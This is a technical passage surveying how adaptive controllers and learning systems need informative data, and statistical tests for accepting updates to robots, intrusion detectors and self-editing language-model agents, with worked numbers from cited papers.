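Suppose the loop has settled at $u = y = 1$. Then $y' = 0$, and the plant equation reduces to $b/c = 1$. The data determine the ratio of $b$ to $c$ but not their individual values, so any two equal estimates fit perfectly. If both estimates equal $p$, the true pole is at $-5/p$.

| Both estimates | Error on the constant data | Gain $k$ | True pole |
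|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 49 | −50 |
| −0.2 | 0 | −26 | +25 |

With estimates of 2, the loop is stable but half as fast as intended. With estimates of 0.1, it is stable in theory, though a gain of 49 would probably be too high for a controller with any delay. With estimates of −0.2, a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in less than 0.3 seconds.

Validating on held-out data from the same quiet period doesn't rule out the last candidate, because that candidate predicts every held-out output exactly and so scores the same as a perfect incumbent. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either, since even a million constant measurements would make the estimate of the ratio more precise but leave $p$ undetermined.

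In a running loop, small noise makes the estimates drift along the line of equal values, and nothing in the data moves them back. When they cross zero, the output begins to swing. The swings contain plenty of information, so the estimator soon finds good values and the loop settles down, but then the estimates start to drift again.

A better estimator doesn't remove the problem. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) proves this for a wide class of algorithms, including any that finds the right parameters from rich, undisturbed data and keeps its estimates within a known range. The proof combines a tiny but varied signal with a disturbance that makes the output exactly match a wrong set of parameters. The estimator must converge on that set, because clean data from a plant with those parameters would look the same. If the signal then jumps to full size, the prediction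 error is as large as the permitted range of parameters allows. Shrinking the disturbance doesn't bring this worst case down to zero, but narrowing the permitted range reduces it. In the example above, using projection to keep the two equal estimates positive would keep the true pole negative.

Tsakalis shows that a burst can happen even without a disturbance if the plant changes slowly during a quiet period. Suppose $b$ and $c$ both slide from 1 to 0.2. The data stay constant, so the estimator cannot detect the change. With the gain still at 4, the pole moves from $-5$ to $-1$, which nobody will notice until something pushes the plant off its target. A dead zone can protect a fixed plant against small disturbances, but it does not protect against this slow change.

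### Persistent excitation

To measure how informative the data are, collect the signals that multiply the unknown parameters into a vector $w$. In the example, $w = (u, -y)$. Then average the products of its entries over a time window of length $T$:

$$M = \frac{1}{T}\int_t^{t+T} w\,w^{\mathsf T}\,d\tau$$

For any direction in parameter space, this matrix gives the average squared change in the model's predictions when the parameters move one unit that way. Its smallest eigenvalue is that average for the direction in which parameter errors are hardest to detect. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) defines a signal as persistently exciting if, for some window length $T$ and level $\alpha > 0$, the smallest eigenvalue of the integral is at least $\alpha$ in every window of length $T$.

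For the constant data $u = y = 1$, the products are all 1 or −1. The eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the zero belongs to the direction in which $b$ and $c$ rise together. Now add a small wave, $u = 1 + 0.2\sin t$. The output follows with a lag, and the matrix becomes

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -1.01 \\ -1.01 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is about 0.005 and its largest is about 2.03. Their ratio, the condition number, is about 400, so estimating the weakest direction as accurately as the strongest takes about 400 times as much data.

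For linear plants, a constant input can determine one parameter and each sine wave can determine two. A plant with $n$ unknown parameters therefore generally needs an input with at least $n/2$ different frequencies, counting the constant part as half. One sine wave is enough for the example, and a plant with eight unknowns needs four. Meeting this requirement ensures only that the smallest eigenvalue is above zero. The input $1 + 0.2\sin t$ more than meets the requirement but still gives a condition number of 400, whereas $\sin t$ alone gives about 7.

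Designers can choose the command they send to an adaptive system, but $w$ also contains the plant's response, which depends on the current estimates. Jenkins and colleagues show that a rich command therefore guarantees only a weaker form of excitation, in which $T$ and $\alpha$ depend on where the system starts. The estimates still converge from any starting point, but no single rate holds for all of them, and in some regions far from the correct values the errors shrink arbitrarily slowly. This makes the system less robust, because engineers cannot guarantee that the error caused by a disturbance stays bounded from every starting point, whereas a uniform exponential rate would keep that error in proportion to the size of the disturbance.

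### Four checks and their blind spots

| Check | What passes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest eigenvalue | Every parameter direction affects the data by more than a set level | Sensor noise raises it, and it depends on the units |
| Condition number | The strongest and weakest directions differ by less than a set factor | All the signals may be too weak |
| Rank of a data matrix | No direction is missing altogether | Arbitrarily small movements are enough |
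| Stored history | The saved measurements cover every direction | The plant may have changed since |

In the two-parameter example, if the plant is held still at $u = y = 1$ and the output sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0 to about 0.005. This is the same value as with the sine wave, although the plant hasn't moved and the data contain nothing new about it. Noise that physically moves the plant, such as a gust, does provide excitation.

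Choosing the level is also difficult, because the definition accepts any positive number. In *Online Approximate Dynamic Programming within Linear Model Validity Regions*, Oke and Kant (2026) simulate a controller that learns three weights. They report a smallest eigenvalue of 3.5 millionths in its worst one-second window and take this as numerical evidence of sufficient excitation. But with their adaptation gain of 200, removing two thirds of the error in the weakest direction would take about 1,400 seconds if every window were that poor. The weights came within about 2% of the best values in 250 seconds, so other windows must have been far more informative.

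Converting the eigenvalue $\lambda$ into an expected estimation error gives a more useful threshold. With $N$ independent measurements and noise of standard deviation $s$, the error in the weakest direction is about $s/\sqrt{N\lambda}$. For the small sine wave, with 1,000 measurements and $s = 0.1$, this is 0.045. The estimates would have to be wrong by 1.41 before the loop became unstable, so the data are good enough despite their condition number.

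Rank tests are common in data-driven predictive control, where recorded data take the place of a model. The controller arranges its past inputs in a Hankel matrix, whose columns are overlapping stretches of the record, each starting one step later than the last. The data pass the test if the matrix's rows are linearly independent. The recorded trajectories of a linear plant can then be combined to give any other short trajectory. With $m$ inputs and stretches of $L$ steps, linear independence requires at least $(m+1)L - 1$ samples. Heinze Faro, Nie and Trodden (2025), in *Persistently Exciting Data-Driven Model Predictive Control*, simulate a plant with two inputs that needs stretches of 38 steps, so the minimum is 113 samples, and they keep 150.

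Persistent excitation requires variety in every time window, which many plants never supply. An estimator that stores past data may need excitation over only one finite period. *Concurrent Learning for Parameter Estimation Using Dynamic State-Derivative Estimators* (Kamalapurkar, Reish and colleagues, 2017) describes one such estimator, which saves a fixed number of measurements. While building a new set, it replaces a saved measurement only if the swap raises the smallest singular value, the counterpart of the smallest eigenvalue, by a preset factor.

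This estimator also has a rule for adopting a whole new data set. Its early measurements are unreliable because its estimates of rates of change take time to settle, so it fills a second set in the background. The new set replaces the old one only if its smallest singular value reaches a preset fraction of the best seen so far and enough time has passed since the last replacement. The parameter errors go to zero under persistent excitation and, under finite excitation, end up within a bound that the designer can shrink by raising the learning gains.

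### Good control produces poor data

A good controller keeps the plant near one operating point, which removes the variation needed for estimation. Galatolo and Lippi (2026), in *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator*, show that this conflict can be severe. In their simulation, the plant's next state is $0.8x + 0.15x^3$ plus random noise, where $x$ is the current state. A compensator has to learn to cancel the cubic term by adjusting four weights, one each for $1$, $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$.

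When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.0044 and the slowest part of the learning takes about 2,300 steps. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.10 lowers the eigenvalue to 0.00013 and increases the time to about 78,000 steps. Learning becomes 34 times slower even though the noise falls by less than half, because the eigenvalue scales with roughly the sixth power of the noise. The designer could not have predicted this by counting frequencies, because the noise contains every frequency but learning the cubic term requires large movements.

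After 40,000 steps at the lower noise level, the weight on $x^3$ had reached only 0.054 instead of 0.15. The compensator was accurate near zero, where the plant spends almost all its time, but wrong outside ±0.5. The reported weights imply an error of about 0.001 at a typical state and 0.09 at $x = 1$. A test on data from normal operation would barely reflect the error at $x = 1$.

In another experiment, Galatolo and Lippi trained the compensator under a strong background controller, which kept the state close to zero. The weight on $x^3$ barely moved from its starting value of 0.28. They then weakened the background controller, as engineers do to make a robot more compliant, and the state moved away from zero and gathered around ±1.4. Even a perfectly trained compensator would have become unstable after the switch, because it would have learned to suit the stronger controller, so weak excitation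 was not the only cause. But the failure scattered the state widely enough to make the data informative, and with adaptation on, the compensator recovered. The plant was simulated, so nothing was damaged, but a real robot might be damaged while learning this way.

The direct remedy is to disturb the plant on purpose. Heinze Faro and colleagues build this into the controller. At each step, the controller works out which inputs would make the Hankel matrix lose rank. Any such inputs form a single value for a plant with one input and a line for a plant with two. The controller must choose an input at least $\varepsilon$ away on either side, so it solves one optimisation problem for each side and uses the solution with the lower objective value. This method can only preserve excitation, so the controller has to begin with an informative record.

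In simulations of four connected water tanks, the exciting controller brought the outputs to their targets, but they kept oscillating because the inputs had to keep moving. A larger $\varepsilon$ gave a lower condition number. While the plant stayed the same, a standard controller with a fixed record also tracked the targets, with a small offset but without this oscillation. When one coefficient of the plant rose steadily, by 44% over the run, the standard controller's output moved away from its target, while the exciting controller's output stayed near it. The theory assumes a plant that doesn't change, so it doesn't guarantee this last result.

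Probing can also be dangerous. Oke and Kant's plant is stable near rest, but nonlinear terms push it away once it moves far enough. Without supervision, their probing signal drove the simulated state to infinity in finite time. They added a supervisor that lets the plant explore only within a radius of 0.30. When the state reaches this boundary and is heading outwards, a brake sets the velocity to zero. If the state is still outside an inner radius of 0.15, the supervisor also suspends learning until the plant has drifted back by itself. The state stayed inside the boundary throughout, with the brake firing as often as every tenth of a second. The scheme depends on an ideal, instantaneous brake and on a plant that returns to rest without control, which rules out an aircraft that needs constant correction.

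### Learning without disturbing the plant

The simplest alternative is to freeze learning while the data are poor. This stops noise from moving the estimates, and the controller keeps values that worked before. However, a frozen estimator cannot follow a plant that changes during the pause, though the poor data would not have revealed some of those changes even if learning had continued. The operator should therefore treat the end of a long quiet period as risky, even if every error signal has been small.

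Replaying old data preserves information about directions that the current data don't cover. In the two-parameter example, a few measurements from start-up, when the output was still rising, would be enough to separate $b$ from $c$. However, after a quadrotor's payload changes, saved data from its earlier turns keep biasing the model towards the old payload. Replacing saved data promptly reduces this problem, but a long quiet period can then fill the record with uninformative measurements unless the system applies a rule like that of Kamalapurkar and colleagues.

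The data need less variety when fewer parameters are updated. Suppose the designer fixes $\hat b$ at 1 and estimates only $c$. Constant data are then enough to determine the estimate, $\hat c = c/b$, and the true pole is at $-5b$. If $b$ is 0.5, the estimate of $c$ is wrong by a factor of two and the loop is half as fast as intended, but the loop remains stable for any positive $b$. Fixing a parameter therefore replaces a random error with a fixed one, which is worthwhile if the fixed parameter is nearly right but not if it is the one that changes.

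### When parameters outnumber data directions

In a neural network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights takes the place of $w$. Each measurement raises the rank of the matrix $M$ by at most one per output. The quadrotor network of Altawaitan and Atanasov has three hidden layers of 64 neurons, or about 10,000 weights, and predicts 12 quantities. $M$ therefore cannot reach full rank with fewer than about 800 measurements, and successive measurements from a smooth flight are nearly identical.

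Some networks fail the eigenvalue test no matter how much data they have. If the neurons use the common ReLU activation, which passes positive values and blocks negative ones, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, so the smallest eigenvalue is always zero. Moving the weights in that direction is harmless because it never affects behaviour. Other directions leave the outputs unchanged on the recent data but alter them elsewhere, which is how the estimates of −0.2 caused harm. The test fails in both cases, so it can't distinguish harmful directions from harmless ones.

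One solution is to adapt only the last layer. *ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) trains the earlier layers in advance to turn a robot's state and commands into a short list of features, then freezes them. The last layer's weight estimates converge to the true values if the smallest eigenvalue of the summed feature products grows without limit. This allows periods with little new information, as long as information keeps arriving. The proof assumes that conditions are stable and that some linear combination of the frozen features describes the robot exactly. The training also discourages features from becoming copies of one another, so that ordinary flight data are more likely to determine each weight separately.

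The low-rank method of Altawaitan and Atanasov adjusts a $p \times p$ matrix in each of four layers, or 100 numbers if $p$ is 5. It chooses the directions of adjustment before the flight, from the dominant patterns in the pretrained weights. This makes the update fast, but the current flight may not excite those directions. Hovering could leave most of the 100 numbers undetermined. A penalty that pulls them towards zero would give a unique answer, but the penalty alone would determine that answer in the undetermined directions.

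Bayesian methods make this dependence visible by reporting an uncertainty with each estimate. In the two-parameter plant, if the designer's initial beliefs about $b$ and $c$ are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, unlimited constant data will establish that the two are equal but leave an 8% probability that they are negative, which is a useful warning. If the initial standard deviations were 0.3, the same data would leave a probability of about one in a million. In a direction that the data don't cover, the posterior uncertainty comes only from the designer's initial belief. With a frozen network, the calculated uncertainty also leaves out the possibility that the network's features omit something important.

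Data can also be varied but unsuitable for learning. *Online Learning of Heterogeneous Locomotion Dynamics under Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-legged robot with an arm. A learned walking policy stays frozen while the system learns how the body moves under that policy, so that the arm can compensate. If someone shoves the robot, the policy reacts strongly and the measurements vary widely. An excitation check could rate these measurements highly, but learning from them would make the model of ordinary walking less accurate because they reflect the robot's response to a shove.

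One learner assigns each measurement a probability of being an ordinary response and weights the update by that probability. A large prediction error lowers the probability, but by less where the model is still uncertain, because the error may come from the model rather than the measurement. The controller also scales the learned correction by its uncertainty and switches it off when the uncertainty exceeds the correction. An update can therefore take effect gradually as evidence accumulates.

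In simulation, with two arms at three mounting positions each, the weighted learner's mean error at the hand was 1 to 2 centimetres, against 4 to 6 for a learner that treats all data alike and 4 to 10 without learning. On a real robot, the weighting suppressed learning during three shoves by hand but still let the model adapt to the steady resistance of a 15-kilogram door. A sudden permanent change will look like a shove at first, so the weighting may delay the response to it. The designer also has to set in advance how common and how large unusual responses are. Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner's error shrinks as data accumulate, but the proof assumes persistently exciting features, and the method does not check for them.

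There is no accepted test of whether the data are informative enough for a deep network in which all the layers adapt. Galatolo and Lippi tried a small network with 25 adjustable weights on their plant, at the lower noise level, and the tracking loss fell to the minimum that the noise allows. But their four-weight compensator was still wrong for large states at the same noise level, so the low loss does not show that the larger network had learned the cubic term. They leave extending their theory to deep networks as an open problem, partly because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour.

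The intrusion detector and the language model have no accepted test for whether their data are informative enough either. For the detector, labelling a random sample of the connections it didn't flag serves much the same purpose as a probing signal, but takes analysts' time. Labels that depend on the detector's own alarms cause a separate problem of bias. The language model takes a training step after every thousand tokens or so, however repetitive the text, and there is no established measure of when a batch is too uniform to learn from. The operator of such a system has to judge each candidate by its behaviour on separate cases, chosen to include conditions missing from the recent data.

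## How much evidence shows that one candidate is better?

An operator can test a candidate's behaviour on only a limited number of cases, so its score is partly luck. If a robot arm succeeds in 15 of 20 trials before an update and 17 of 20 after, the update may have had no effect. The operator therefore has to decide how large a difference matters and test enough cases to detect a difference of that size.

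### What the candidate has to show

An update that teaches a robot a new task can damage its other skills, so *When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) sets separate conditions for new and old tasks. On the new task, the candidate's success rate must exceed the incumbent's by at least a required gain. On each old task, its success rate may fall below that of a stored reference version by no more than an allowed loss. Both margins are five percentage points in the paper's worked example. With two old tasks, the candidate must pass all three comparisons.

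For each comparison, the test computes a confidence interval for the true difference in success rate from the trial results. It adopts the candidate if every interval is entirely on the right side of its threshold, and rejects it if any interval is entirely on the wrong side. Otherwise it defers the decision. If the required gain is five points, an interval from 6 to 14 passes, one from −3 to 4 fails, and one from 1 to 12 is inconclusive. The operator has to set the tasks, the margins and the number of trials before seeing any results.

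*Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies similar conditions on a real robot arm. A vision-language model controls the arm using an explicit model of the arm's body and stored knowledge about the outcomes of actions. The vision-language model's weights stay fixed, while the body model and stored knowledge change with experience. To test a revised body model, the system compares how well the new and old versions predict the effects of the same recorded motions. The new version has to predict better in new conditions and stay accurate in the old ones. An interrupted attempt still counts as one of the planned trials, so nobody can replace it with a later success.

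### Comparing on the same cases

Total scores alone do not show how strong the evidence is that one version is better. Suppose the incumbent succeeds on 80 of 100 cases and the candidate succeeds on 85 of the same 100. The candidate may have won five cases that the incumbent lost, with identical results on the other 95, or it may have won 20 and lost 15. If neither version were better, chance would produce a split at least as favourable to the candidate as 5 to 0 about 3% of the time, and one at least as favourable as 20 to 15 about 25% of the time.

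A paired comparison runs both versions on the same cases and records where they differ. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes such a test for language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts. The test discards every case that both versions pass or both fail, which removes the effect of some cases being easier than others. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining case.

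Paired comparison is easy for the intrusion detector, because two classifiers can score the same labelled connection. It is harder for a robot, because someone has to restore the starting position between runs, and for a quadrotor, because no two flights have exactly the same gusts.

Published results often omit the paired outcomes. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, examined claims of record scores on robot benchmarks and asked whether each claimed gain would be statistically significant under every set of paired outcomes that fits the published averages. On the widely used LIBERO benchmark, 19.8% of the claims met this standard, compared with 73.7% on RoboTwin 2.0. The remaining claims may still be true, since the averages alone are often not enough to determine whether a gain is significant.

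### Why one bound needs 4,229 pairs and another needs 117

Score each pair +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the reference succeeds, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the difference in success rate. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average is likely to be from its true value, using only the range of possible scores. In Ma and Wu's version, the interval extends on either side of the average by

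$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2m/\alpha)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $m$ is the number of comparisons, and $\alpha$ is the error rate allowed for this update. Ma and Wu allow a total error rate of 5% and assign 3.04% to the first update and the rest to later ones.

Now suppose the candidate behaves exactly as the reference did on an old task, so every pair scores 0. The test can rule out a loss of five points only if $r$ is at most 0.05. With three comparisons, this requires

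$$n \ge \frac{2\ln(197.4)}{0.05^2} \approx 4{,}228.2$$

or 4,229 pairs. Running two policies in each of three comparisons then takes 25,374 episodes, where an episode is one run of one policy. The number is so large because the inequality also has to cover a candidate that wins half of all pairs and loses the other half, whose average would vary much more. It takes no account of the fact that these two policies never differed.

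The paired binomial method counts wins and losses separately and bounds the rate of each. It divides a 3.04% error rate equally among twelve bounds (an upper and a lower bound on both the win rate and the loss rate, in each of three comparisons), which leaves about 0.25% for each. If the candidate truly lost 5% of pairs, the chance of seeing no loss in $n$ pairs would be $0.95^n$, which falls to 0.25% at $n = 117$. So 117 pairs without a difference are enough to rule out a 5% loss rate at that error rate, and the three comparisons take 702 episodes. The intervals are standard ones from 1934, and Ma and Wu do not claim that they are new.

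The saving depends on how rarely the two policies disagree. If the candidate won 5% of the pairs on an old task and lost another 5%, its success rate would be unchanged, but the same method would need about 640 pairs to show that.

Proving a gain usually costs more, because a gain consists of disagreements. A run of identical results can rule out a loss but can never demonstrate an improvement. The candidate has to win pairs, and the number of wins varies from sample to sample. The wins also have to show that the true gain is above the required five points, so the cost depends on how far above five it is. For a candidate that never loses a pair, the paired binomial method with the same error rate needs roughly the following:

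| True gain on the new task | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 7 points | 1,700 |
| 10 points | 430 |
| 30 points | 60 |

These figures assume that the wins occur exactly as often as expected. The real count falls short about half the time, so a reliable test needs more pairs. When the gain is very large, the old tasks take up the larger share of the test's resources.

### What happened in simulation

Ma and Wu tried these tests on a simulated policy that moves an object to a target with a single push. The ten tasks differ in how easily the object moves. The policy starts with two of them, and the other eight arrive one at a time, each with a proposed update. At each step, the learner produces four candidates from demonstrations and uses a learned simulator to pick one. The simulator's scores never count as evidence in the test. With 32 random seeds, this gives 256 proposed updates.

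In one experiment, every test evaluated the same series of candidates under a fixed limit on episodes per update. Ma and Wu included a third method, the empirical Bernstein bound, which accounts for the observed variation but has larger constants than the binomial method.

| Method | Pairs needed if nothing differs (first update) | Adopted with 2,000 episodes | Adopted with 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
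| Hoeffding | 4,229 | 0 of 256 | 0 of 256 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 559 | 0 of 256 | 195 of 256 |
| Paired binomial | 117 | 81 of 256 | 229 of 256 |

At the first update, 2,000 episodes provide 333 pairs per comparison and 20,000 provide 3,333. The Hoeffding test therefore could not have adopted any candidate, however good. With 200 episodes, all three methods deferred every time. None of the adopted updates violated the conditions.

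The binomial test also ran out of data at the 2,000-episode limit. Each new task adds another old task to protect, so the episodes are split among more comparisons, while the error rate allowed for each update shrinks. At the fourth update, the test has 166 pairs per comparison but would need 185 even if the policies never differed. A run can therefore adopt at most three of the eight updates.

Another experiment closed the loop, so each decision determined which policy the next update started from. Here an opportunity means a step at which at least one of the four candidates meets all the conditions. These are the results with 2,000 episodes per update:

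| Rule | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Hoeffding test | 0% | 100% | 31.4% |
| Paired binomial test | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% |
| Train on the new task only, no test | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% |
| Replay, no test | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Over 32 runs, the binomial test adopted 95 updates, one fewer than its budget allowed. Most of the 60.4% of missed opportunities therefore came from having too few episodes rather than from unlucky samples.

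Replay, which mixes demonstrations of old tasks into each round of training, learned every task without any test. Fifteen of its 256 updates violated the conditions, all because the gain on the new task was too small, not because they damaged an old one. A policy that already succeeds almost every time has no room for the required five-point gain. Training only on the new task lowered success on earlier tasks by about 80 points on average, which is the kind of damage the test guards against. In this simulation, a better training method helped more than a test, but an operator who skips the test needs some other reason to trust the training method.

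The simulation favoured both approaches. The replay memory was large enough to hold every demonstration. At each step, one of the four candidates changed only the new task's parameter and left the old behaviour unchanged, which is the easiest case for the binomial test. A neural network that shares its weights across tasks would probably differ from its predecessor more often and require more pairs. The policy was also always given the task's identity, and success depended on a single number. Ma and Wu present the results as a diagnostic for acceptance tests and leave real robots and large robot models to later work.

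### Missed opportunities

A false positive here means adopting a candidate that isn't better, and a false negative means failing to adopt one that is. A test usually comes with a guaranteed limit on false positives, but the rate of false negatives depends on the size of the real gain and the amount of data. A test that rejects every candidate meets any limit on false positives. The system will then have no harmful adoptions and no forgetting, but it will also have stopped learning.

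The way errors are reported can hide the fact that a test adopts nothing. For such a test, the share of adoptions that were harmful is zero divided by zero. Ma and Wu leave this figure undefined. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) defines it as zero, which gives the test a perfect score. The paper also reports the share of improving candidates that each test adopts, which reveals the problem because it is zero for a test that adopts nothing.

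Ma and Wu count missed opportunities by update step instead of by candidate. If all four candidates at a step are good and the test adopts one, their method counts no missed opportunities, whereas counting by candidate would give a 75% miss rate even though the system could adopt only one. They also count an opportunity as missed if the system adopts a bad candidate when a good one was available. This is why training on the new task alone missed 99.4% of its opportunities despite adopting every update.

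The measure requires knowing how good the rejected candidates were. In the simulation, Ma and Wu could score every candidate on all 4,096 starting conditions of each task. Outside a simulation, the operator would need a large separate sample and would have to use part of it to score candidates that will never enter service.

Gao and colleagues compared several tests for deciding whether to adopt changes that language-model agents make to their own prompts, memory and workflows. Two of the tests came from *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which requires a statistical certificate of improvement for every change. Across 30 runs of 30 proposed updates each, the version with a Bernstein bound adopted no updates and the one with a Hoeffding bound adopted three. When the agents kept every candidate with a higher validation score, an average of 45.59% of adopted updates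 were no better than what they replaced.

Gao and colleagues' test reduced that share to 2.78%. It requires only evidence that the candidate is not worse by ten points or more, a standard that clinical trials call non-inferiority and that takes less data to meet than proof of a gain. Even so, the test accepted only 11% to 21% of the improving candidates, depending on the task and model. Agents using it still improved by an average of 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 under the rule that kept every candidate with a higher score.

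Missed candidates therefore do these agents little harm, whereas in the pushing simulation they lowered final success by 40 points. One likely explanation is that many different prompt changes can produce the same improvement, so a later candidate can make up for a missed one. In the pushing simulation, each update teaches a different task that doesn't come back. An intrusion detector facing a new kind of attack is closer to the pushing case, because attacks get through while the test holds back a good update.

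### Estimating a candidate's performance from old data

Paired trials require running the candidate, but *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) showed how to test a candidate using only records of the incumbent's decisions. Many later acceptance tests use the paper's central rule, which is to change the policy only if the data show, at a chosen confidence level, that the new one performs at least as well as a set baseline.

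Their method applies to policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities, such as a system that selects advertisements. Each record, called a trajectory, lists the situations $s_t$, the actions $a_t$ and the rewards. The total reward, or return, is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. To estimate what the candidate would have earned, the method multiplies each return by an importance weight:

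$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_c(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_c$ and $\pi_b$ are the probabilities the candidate and the incumbent give to the recorded action, and $T$ is the number of steps. A trajectory that the candidate would have produced twice as often as the incumbent counts double. The average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's performance, provided the incumbent has some chance of taking any action the candidate might take.

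The weight is a product over time steps, so its variance can grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory. Suppose the incumbent chooses between two actions with equal probability and the candidate chooses one of them 70% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.4 or 0.6. The average weight is always 1, but its average square is $1.16^T$, which is 4.4 after 10 steps and about 1,670 after 50. A typical 50-step trajectory has a weight of about 0.01, and the estimate depends on a few trajectories with very large weights. Even if every return were 1, getting a standard error of 0.05 would take about 1,400 trajectories of 10 steps or 670,000 trajectories of 50 steps.

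Thomas and colleagues use a fifth of the trajectories to find one promising candidate and keep the rest for a single test of it. If the lower confidence bound on its performance is below the baseline, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the incumbent stays. This result can mean either that the candidate is bad or that there is too little data to tell, so it doesn't distinguish rejection from deferral.

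Three ways of computing the bound were compared. One makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. On Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, this method found an improvement with 900 trajectories. Limiting how far the candidate could move from the initial policy reduced this to 400. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, could find improvements with as few as 50 trajectories, but its error rate is only approximate. On Mountain Car, the rate of wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% for every version, and the allowed rate was 5%.

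The guarantee assumes that the environment does not change, and it applies to each update separately. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper's figure for repeated use, which had understated how the risk adds up over many updates.

Later researchers tried to get more out of the same data. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance weights with a learned model of the returns, so the weights only have to correct the model's errors. On Mountain Car this led to much larger improvements, mainly because ordinary importance weighting could not be used to approve policies that differed much from the incumbent. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) drops the weights and keeps the incumbent's behaviour wherever the data contain too few examples. Its experiments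 include the 2015 method for comparison, but at confidence levels of 10% and even zero, which are far too low to count as high confidence.

*Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the 2015 rule to driving policies, so a candidate replaces the current policy when the lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. But the rule treats that estimate as exact, even though it also comes from limited data. A paired comparison avoids this mistake by measuring the uncertainty in the difference between the two policies.

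### Stopping as soon as the evidence is sufficient

Robot trials are slow, so researchers typically run between 10 and 60 per policy. A conventional test fixes the number in advance. If the result is unclear, running more trials and testing again raises the risk of a false positive above the stated rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test that spreads the permitted risk of a false positive over a planned maximum number of trials. The evaluator can check the results after every trial and stop once they are conclusive. If they are still inconclusive at the maximum, the test ends without a decision.

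On a real two-armed robot, the test needed about 20 trials of each version to show that a longer-trained policy folded towels better, succeeding 92% of the time compared with 56%. In two other comparisons, the success rates differed by 9 and 8 percentage points, and the test was still inconclusive after 100 trials. An operator who can run only 50 trials can therefore detect a badly undertrained policy, but usually not a five-point change in success rate.

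Finer scores can reduce the number of trials needed, because pass-or-fail scoring treats a robot that completes 90% of a task the same as one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) extended sequential testing to partial credit and other bounded scores. On robot data, this method needed up to 50% fewer trials than sequential pass-or-fail tests, and up to 70% fewer than tests with a fixed number of trials.

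ZayxShawn's test for language agents works like a bet with a starting stake of 1. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 whenever the candidate wins a case on which the two versions differ, and by 0.5 whenever it loses one. The candidate is adopted if the stake reaches 20, as it would after eight wins in a row from the start. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines a similar paired sequential test with the abstention rule of Thomas and colleagues.

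In ZayxShawn's experiments, removing a harmful instruction from the prompt raised accuracy by 57 points on one model, and the test detected this improvement in every run. When a gain of only about 18 points was available, the agents gained 14 on average. The fixed size of the bet makes small gains harder to detect. A candidate that wins 60% of the differing cases is clearly better, but its stake tends to shrink because the break-even point is about 63%. Smaller bets would lower that point but take longer to confirm large gains. Where missing an improvement would do more harm than adopting a candidate by mistake, ZayxShawn recommends allowing a higher error rate or using more test cases.

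## What goes wrong when the test is repeated for every update?

Suppose the operator of the intrusion detector proposes a new candidate every week, and the acceptance test accepts a worthless candidate 5% of the time. If 20 candidates in a row are worthless and the tests are independent, the chance of adopting at least one of them is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. After a year of such candidates, it is 93%. Each test still has the promised 5% error rate, but the operator needs to know how likely the detector is to have become worse by the end of the year.

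Losses can build up even if the test never makes a mistake. An operator may let a candidate do slightly worse on familiar attacks in return for catching a new one. If the operator allows each update to lose one percentage point relative to the model it replaces, ten updates may lose ten points. More data makes false adoptions rarer but doesn't prevent this decline, because every adoption followed the rule.

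ZayxShawn found that false adoptions accumulated in language-model agents that edit their own prompts. Under the usual rule, an agent keeps any edit that raises its score on a fixed set of problems (here, 40). When no large improvement was available, the agents adopted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these did not improve performance on separate problems. The weakest agent lost 4.9 percentage points. With the betting test described earlier, the agents adopted almost no edits and stayed at their starting level.

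### Bio-creep in medical software

The term "bio-creep" comes from drug trials. A new drug can be approved if a trial shows that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, the last drug in the series may be far worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, asked whether the same could happen to diagnostic software that keeps updating.

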